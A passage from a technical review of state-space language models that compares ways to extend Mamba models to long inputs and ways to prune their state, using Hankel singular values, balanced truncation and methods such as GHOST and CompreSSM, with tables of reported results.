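In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that focusing on the step sizes is a mistake. They plot exp(a), the eigenvalue at a step size of 1, and find values close to 0 and close to 1 throughout a Mamba-2 model. According to their theory, eigenvalues near 1 make the state explode on long inputs and eigenvalues near 0 make it vanish.

This argument is reasonable about slow modes, which do accumulate more input, but it is wrong that a mode's state vanishes when its eigenvalue is 0. In the paper's recurrence, such a mode forgets the past but still holds the latest input. The paper's formula for the size of the state tends to zero in this case because it leaves out the latest input's contribution.

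To fix this, they scale the rates by one constant per layer, which they calibrate on 20 texts of the intended length, and leave all other weights unchanged. They compare this with MambaExtend, an earlier method from another group, which scales the step sizes instead. The table gives some of their perplexities on the books in PG-19.

| Model and method | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
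| Mamba 1.4B, unchanged | 9.7 | 17.5 | 59.8 | 444 |
| DeciMamba | 11.5 | 19.8 | 24.9 | 28.5 |
| Step sizes scaled | 4.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1,648 |
| Rates scaled | 5.3 | 6.9 | 14.9 | 19.1 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, unchanged | 9.5 | 116 | 634 | 1,479 |
| LongMamba | 10.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Step sizes scaled | 4.3 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 27.5 |
| Rates scaled | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

For Mamba-2, scaling the rates is clearly better than scaling the step sizes on long texts. For the Mamba model, scaling the step sizes is better at every length up to 32,000 tokens but fails badly at 64,000. For a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, scaling the step sizes was better up to 16,000 tokens, and scaling the rates was better beyond that. On LongBench, a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 8.8 without scaling, 13.6 with scaled step sizes and 15.0 with scaled rates.

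The perplexities at 2,000 tokens are suspicious. The models were trained at this length, yet adjusting one number per layer appears to halve the perplexity. Training would surely have already produced such an easy improvement. The calibrated and unchanged models may not have been scored on the same text or in the same way, so comparing the two kinds of scaling with each other is safer than comparing either with the unchanged model.

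#### Can the two explanations be told apart?

The decay alone cannot distinguish them, because a mode's gain depends only on its rate multiplied by the accumulated step size. The two remedies differ in what they do to new inputs. If s is the constant for a layer, they give

Rates scaled: h_t = exp(sΔ_t a) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

Step sizes scaled: h_t = exp(sΔ_t a) h_(t-1) + sΔ_t B_t x_t

With the same s, the second state is s times the first at every token. The remedies therefore give this layer the same spectrum and memory, and differ only in the size of the recurrence's output relative to the rest of the block. The advantage of scaling the rates in Mamba-2 may come more from the size of that output than from the spectrum.

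This conclusion assumes that the constant multiplies the rates. Lu and colleagues mostly describe their method this way, but in some captions they refer to scaling log(A), the logarithm of the rates' magnitudes. Scaling the logarithm would raise each magnitude to a power and change the ratios between fast and slow modes. Multiplying all the step sizes by the same factor cannot change those ratios, so the two remedies would then test different spectra.

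Input length also helps separate the explanations. The rates are fixed after training, but the accumulated step size changes between a text of 2,000 tokens and one of 64,000. The rates determine how severely each mode responds to that change, so both belong in the explanation. Ben-Kish and colleagues blame the rates and the sum of the step sizes together, so the disagreement is narrower than Lu and colleagues suggest.

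A bigger gap in the account based on decay is that it does not explain why the perplexity rises from 9.5 to 1,479. A model that had forgotten everything except the last 2,000 tokens could not find a code it read 60,000 tokens ago, but it should still predict the next word about as well as it does on a text of 2,000 tokens. For its predictions to get this much worse, its state must have become unlike anything it met in training.

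#### Growth of the state

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence of such a change. They measured the size (norm) of the states in every layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on PG-19 and on ProofPile, a collection of mathematical text. The table gives the largest size at each length.

| Text | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
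| ProofPile | 131 | 175 | 893 | 1,331 | 1,142 | 1,131 | 1,158 |
| PG-19 | 159 | 161 | 166 | 876 | 1,241 | 1,202 | 1,243 |

On PG-19, the state grows fivefold between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, while the unchanged model's perplexity rises from 10.5 to 25.5. This supports the idea that oversized states start the failure. Lu and colleagues call the trend divergent, but the largest state stops growing at about 16,000 tokens. Perplexity then rises another thirteenfold, so something else must also be going wrong, perhaps in layers with smaller states.

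Only very slow modes should keep growing beyond the training length. Under random input, a mode with a timescale of 500 tokens has practically reached its final size after 2,000 tokens. A mode with a timescale of 10,000 tokens would grow only by a further factor of 1.7, or 5.5 if all its inputs pointed in the same direction. The largest state on PG-19 grew by a factor of 7.7 after 2,000 tokens, which suggests that the gates or the inputs also changed.

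Larger step sizes could contribute to this growth. The released code scales each input by the step size, so making every step four times larger roughly doubles the typical size of a slow mode under random input. It also shortens the mode's memory to a quarter. The drift that Ben-Kish and colleagues found in layers 16 and 17 could therefore cause both excessive forgetting and oversized states. Ben-Kish and colleagues studied a different model from Lu and colleagues, so recording step sizes and state sizes together in one model would be a useful test.

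The two problems also need opposite corrections. A layer that forgets too fast should have a calibrated constant below 1, while a layer whose state grows too large may benefit from a constant above 1, which makes it forget faster. Lu and colleagues point out that MambaExtend's calibration produced constants above 1 for some layers and still improved performance on long texts. This is good evidence that not every layer forgets too fast.

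Contrary to the decay account, *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) attributes the failure to oversized states that leave the model unable to forget. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) found no such effect. Its models read patches of an image and then answered queries about it, and the number of state dimensions had no observable effect on how well they handled longer inputs. The length used in training mattered most. Mamba handled extra queries much better than extra patches, which suggests that storing more content is harder for it than processing more tokens. Images may differ from language in this respect, and the pretrained Mamba-3 models described earlier avoid the problem on text, with a steady perplexity up to 64,000 tokens.

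## Removing modes to find out which ones matter

Rescaling a layer's decay rates changes all its modes at once. Researchers can instead delete some modes and measure how much worse the model performs, to find out which parts of the state it depends on. Most of this work aims at pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. A mode's timescale alone is a poor basis for choosing what to delete.

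### Slow modes and important modes

A Hankel singular value combines a mode's weight and timescale into one measure of its importance. Take the mode z_t = λz_(t-1) + bx_t with output cz_t, and measure the energy of a signal by the sum of its squares. Suppose the inputs stop once the mode has reached a value z. Its outputs from that moment are cz, cλz, cλ²z and so on, with a total energy of

|c|²|z|² / (1 − |λ|²)

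Many different inputs could have brought the mode from zero to z. The one with the least energy has

|z|²(1 − |λ|²) / |b|²

Dividing the first energy by the second and taking the square root gives the mode's Hankel singular value:

σ = |cb| / (1 − |λ|²) = |w| / (1 − |λ|²)

This is the largest possible ratio between the size of the outputs after a given moment and the size of the inputs before it. The table compares it with two other measures. Peak gain, |w|/(1 − |λ|), is the most the mode can amplify a steady input, whether constant or oscillating. The last column shows the typical output when the input is random with unit variance.

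| Eigenvalue and weight | Timescale (steps) | Hankel singular value | Peak gain | Typical output, random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, weight 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5, weight 1 | 1.4 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| 0.99, weight 0.03 | 99.5 | 1.51 | 3.0 | 0.21 |

The slow mode lasts 69 times as long as the fast mode, but its Hankel singular value is well under half as large. Tripling the slow mode's weight gives it the larger Hankel singular value and the larger peak gain, yet under random input its output is still less than a fifth of the fast mode's. This is because a steady input adds up in a slow mode, while random inputs largely cancel. Which mode matters more therefore depends on the layer's input.

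### Balanced truncation

Scoring modes separately ignores how they overlap. Balanced truncation, a standard method in control theory, takes the overlap into account. It starts from two matrices called Gramians. The controllability Gramian P measures how strongly inputs can drive each direction of the state, and the observability Gramian Q measures how much output energy each direction produces. For a diagonal layer with real modes, one input and one output, their entries are

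P_ij = b_i b_j / (1 − λ_i λ_j)

Q_ij = c_i c_j / (1 − λ_i λ_j)

(For complex modes, one factor in each product becomes its complex conjugate.) The diagonal entries describe single modes, and the off-diagonal entries describe overlaps between pairs of modes.

Ezoe and Sato (2024), in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, point out that the main directions of the Gramians P and Q generally differ. A direction that inputs drive strongly may hardly affect the output, so neither Gramian alone is enough to decide what to discard. The next step is to change coordinates so that both Gramians become the same diagonal matrix. Its entries are the layer's Hankel singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_N, which are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. A change of basis K turns PQ into K(PQ)K⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, so the Hankel singular values, unlike activation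 sizes, do not depend on the coordinates chosen for the state.

The engineer then keeps the first r balanced coordinates and deletes the rest. For any input, the size of the resulting error in the output is at most

2(σ_(r+1) + … + σ_N)

times the size of the input, where size means the square root of energy. The guarantee covers the linear recurrence and not the network around it.

In the earlier layer whose response peaks 69 steps after an input (eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98, weights 1 and −1), the modes taken separately have Hankel singular values of 50.3 and 25.3. The modes largely cancel, so the layer as a whole has values of 29.8 and 4.8. If both input coefficients are 1, the balanced coordinate to keep is proportional to z_1 − 0.61z_2, which mixes the two modes. Keeping only this coordinate gives an error of at most 9.6 times the input, whereas deleting the faster mode gives an error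 of up to 50 times the input and deleting the slower one up to 100 times.

The reduced layer has a single eigenvalue of about 0.996 and a timescale of about 240 steps, longer than that of either original mode. It only roughly approximates the original layer, which does not respond immediately to an input as the reduced one does. Timescales read from a compressed model may therefore not match any in the original.

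Balanced coordinates sometimes stay close to the modes. For the pair above, the off-diagonal entry of P is 94 per cent of the geometric mean of the diagonal entries. For two modes of magnitude 0.99 with equal input coefficients and phases π/10 apart, it is 6 per cent. Well-separated oscillating modes therefore stay nearly distinct unless their Hankel singular values are almost equal, but slow real modes with similar decay rates mix heavily.

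### Deleting whole modes

Balancing destroys the diagonal form that makes these models fast, unless the result is diagonalised again. In *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024) avoid this by deleting whole modes, ranked by peak gain. They divide each mode's squared gain by the sum of the squared gains of that mode and all stronger ones in its layer, which makes scores comparable between layers. Without retraining, removing an average of 33 per cent of the modes in the state-space model S5 over ten tasks lowered accuracy by 0.52 points.

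Comparing layers was crucial. The table gives accuracy after removing 30 per cent of the modes by each of three rules, all based on the same peak gains.

| Rule | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Weakest 30 per cent in every layer | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Weakest modes in the whole model | 57.2 | 69.2 |
| Weakest modes relative to their layer | 94.5 | 98.0 |

A mode with a small gain can be essential if its whole layer has small gains, because later layers may amplify or depend on the mode's small output. A small Hankel singular value doesn't show that a mode is unimportant either, because it only describes the mode's effect on its own layer's output.

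Gwak and colleagues found that fast-decaying and high-frequency modes were more likely to be removed. This is partly because peak gain, the score, has 1 − |λ| in its denominator, and the zero-order hold that S5 uses gives modes with large continuous rates or frequencies smaller input coefficients. The evidence that slow modes matter more is the accuracy that remains after the deletions, since the list of deleted modes is not independent evidence.

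The score also doesn't account for overlap between modes. Gwak and colleagues bound the energy of the error by adding the squared gains of the deleted modes. But deleting two identical modes with a gain of 1 can change the output by 2, giving an error energy of 4 when the bound is 2. *AIRE-Prune* (Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) replaces peak gain with the total energy of a mode's response to a single input, |w|²/(1 − |λ|²), and treats these energies as approximately additive. For the cancelling pair above, the energies add up to 75.5, while the layer's actual response has an energy of 8.4. Deleting the faster mode would raise the response's energy to 50.3.

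Padhy and colleagues report that, on average over the six Long Range Arena tasks, removing 60.8 per cent of S5's modes lowered accuracy by 0.29 points. This result needs replication. On four tasks, the pruned accuracy equals the unpruned accuracy to two decimal places, in one case after 80 per cent of the modes were removed. That would be surprising even if pruning did no harm, because the unpruned figures come from Gwak and colleagues, who trained their own models with three random seeds. On Retrieval, the only task where both methods removed the same share of S5's modes, the older method was slightly more accurate, at 90.4 per cent against 90.1.

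### Shrinking the state during training

Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, apply balanced truncation during training. Their method, CompreSSM, pauses training at intervals, computes each layer's Hankel singular values, and keeps the fewest directions whose values add up to a chosen share of the total. It then diagonalises the smaller system and resumes training. This is safe only if weak directions seldom become important later. Chahine and colleagues prove a limit on how far the values can move in one training step. More importantly, they found in experiments that after a short initial period, the strong directions mostly kept their order and the weak ones stayed weak.

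The method was tested on LRUs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the best three runs. Sequential MNIST consists of handwritten digits read one pixel at a time.

| Task | State dimension, before and after | Compressed during training | Small from the start | Full size throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 384 to 57 | 84.4 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 384 to 93 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
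| Sequential MNIST | 256 to 13 | 95.9 | 92.6 | 97.3 |
| Pathfinder | 256 to 35 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 98.3 |

On CIFAR-10, a model cut down to 57 states can still perform fairly well, but a model trained with 57 states from the start performs worse. The extra states evidently help the model learn, even though it can later do without them. On Pathfinder, small models learned well from the start, so starting with a larger one brought no benefit.

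#### Which directions to keep

In a separate experiment to test the selection rule, Chahine and colleagues trained a one-layer LRU on sequential MNIST with ten random seeds and cut its state size from 256 to 32 in four steps, all within the first tenth of training. When they deleted the directions with the smallest Hankel singular values, performance barely dropped compared with the full model. Deleting directions at random caused clear drops. Those models partly recovered and ended slightly above models that had a state size of 32 from the start. Deleting the directions with the largest values caused severe drops, and the models did not recover in the remaining nine tenths of training.

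This is good evidence that Hankel singular values identify directions that a model needs, at least in a small LRU on an easy task. It does not show that the slowest modes are the ones to keep, because the deleted directions were mixtures of modes. Comparing the effects of removing the fastest and the slowest modes from the same model would test timescale directly.

The rule was much less useful for Mamba. On IMDb, Chahine and colleagues reduced the average state dimension per channel from 128 to about 12, and deleting directions at random did about as well as balanced truncation, though less consistently. Their finding that accuracy on this task hardly depends on the size of Mamba's state explains this better than the reason they give, which is that a handful of directions held most of the energy. Random deletion on this scale would discard most of that handful, so concentrating the energy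 there should make random deletion do worse.

Their procedure for Mamba may also misjudge some coordinates, because it averages B, C and the step size over many inputs and then balances the resulting time-invariant system. If a coordinate's B is 1 for half the tokens and −1 for the other half, its average is zero and the coordinate looks unused, although the model writes to it at every token.

The training objective also affects how much of a state can be removed. In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) add a penalty on the Hankel singular values during training so that balanced truncation can later remove more of each layer. When Chahine and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on sequential MNIST, the full model scored 95.9 per cent, 1.4 points less than without the penalty, but it still scored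 95.8 per cent after they cut its state from 256 to 28. Training with the penalty was about 16 times slower.

### Deleting state coordinates in Mamba-2

In Mamba-2, all the coordinates in a head share one eigenvalue, so they cannot be ranked by timescale. In *GHOST*, Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026) rank them by their contribution to the output. They run the model on sample texts and, at every token, multiply each coordinate's value by its current readout coefficient and square the product. They sum these squares over tokens, average the sums over texts, heads and channels, and take the square root. Heads in a group share B and C, so deleting a coordinate removes it from the whole group.

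When only one coordinate is removed, this score measures exactly how much the recurrence's output changes on the sample texts. For several coordinates, it again ignores the overlap between them. Menezes and Kyrillidis prune one layer at a time and recompute the next layer's inputs, so that later scores reflect earlier deletions.

The table shows the effect of deleting half the state coordinates of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Taylor pruning uses gradients to estimate how much each deletion would increase the loss. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with short questions.

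| Rule | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | LAMBADA accuracy | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 13.17 | 65.6 | 73.3 |
| GHOST | 14.23 | 51.8 | 73.1 |
| Taylor | 13.94 | 59.2 | 72.9 |
| Random | 17.77 | 31.2 | 70.9 |
| Smallest weights | 29.34 | 17.5 | 70.1 |

Menezes and Kyrillidis emphasise the perplexity increase of about one point, but the 14-point drop on LAMBADA is a much larger loss. Someone who tested only on PIQA might conclude that half the state does almost nothing, since even the worst rule lowers the score there by just three points. PIQA's short questions probably make little use of the recurrence's memory.

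The averaging in the score may contribute to the loss on LAMBADA. If a coordinate contributes 0.3 at each of 2,000 tokens, its squared contributions add up to 180, while a coordinate that contributes 5 at a single token gets only 25. GHOST would delete the second coordinate before the first, even if that single token was the only one whose prediction depended on distant context.

Deleting the coordinates with the smallest weights was worse than deleting at random. Menezes and Kyrillidis found no positive correlation between the size of the weights that produce B and C and a coordinate's measured contribution. One reason may be that the size of those weights is partly arbitrary. Doubling the weights for one coordinate of B and halving the short-convolution filter that follows doesn't change the function the model computes.

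Both parts of the score are useful. At 50 per cent deletion, ranking by the state's energy alone gave a perplexity of 14.56, and ranking by the readout coefficient alone gave 16.16. The comparison with Taylor pruning is less clear. At 70 per cent deletion, perplexity was 16.2 with GHOST and 4,255 with Taylor, but Taylor's scores all came from the unpruned model, so the difference may be due more to GHOST recomputing its scores after each layer than to the scores themselves. With only eight sample texts and 50 per cent deletion, Taylor did better, with a perplexity of 13.30 compared with 14.28 for GHOST.

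Menezes and Kyrillidis also pruned Zamba2, a family of hybrids in which Mamba-2 layers alternate with shared attention layers. In the 1.2-billion-parameter version, pruning with GHOST raised perplexity from 11.15 to 11.80, while random deletion raised it to 452. The recurrent state is evidently still necessary in this hybrid, even with attention, although we can't tell from perplexity which information the state supplies.

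### Interpreting a harmless deletion

If deleting a mode does no harm, the model doesn't need that mode when the rest of the model is intact, but it may still have been using it. When two modes, or a mode and an attention head, supply the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both removes the information. Pruning results therefore describe sets of modes, and a mode that is safe to delete from the full model may become essential after other modes are deleted.

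Other parts of a model can also compensate for a deletion without retraining. Mamba-2 normalises the gated output of its recurrence, so if a deletion halved every channel's output, the normalisation would restore it and the input to later layers would not change. When training continues after the deletion, as in CompreSSM, the remaining weights can take over the lost function. The random deletions on sequential MNIST show that this recovery can be substantial but incomplete. Harm from a deletion also needs careful interpretation, because the rest of the network has adapted to the deleted part, as removing the phases from Mamba-3 showed.

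Using WikiText-2 for both GHOST's scores and its main test adds another uncertainty. Menezes and Kyrillidis argue that the chosen coordinates are important in general, because the pruned model also did well on code and mathematics. But its score on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, fell from 6.7 to 5.5 per cent, a difference of two problems. On multiple-choice mathematics, the full model scored 21.4 per cent and the pruned one 25.7, both close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Neither test can show whether the scores would have selected the same coordinates on other kinds of text.

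An analyst could separate timescale from importance by sorting an LRU's modes into four groups (slow or fast, with high or low Hankel singular values) and deleting equal numbers from each. The task should require information from a known distance, such as copying an input from 500 steps ago. If deleting slow modes with low values doesn't hurt performance, but deleting slow modes with high values does, a long timescale is not enough to make a mode important. Repeating the test with inputs only five steps old would show whether the same slow modes still matter when the task no longer needs long memory.
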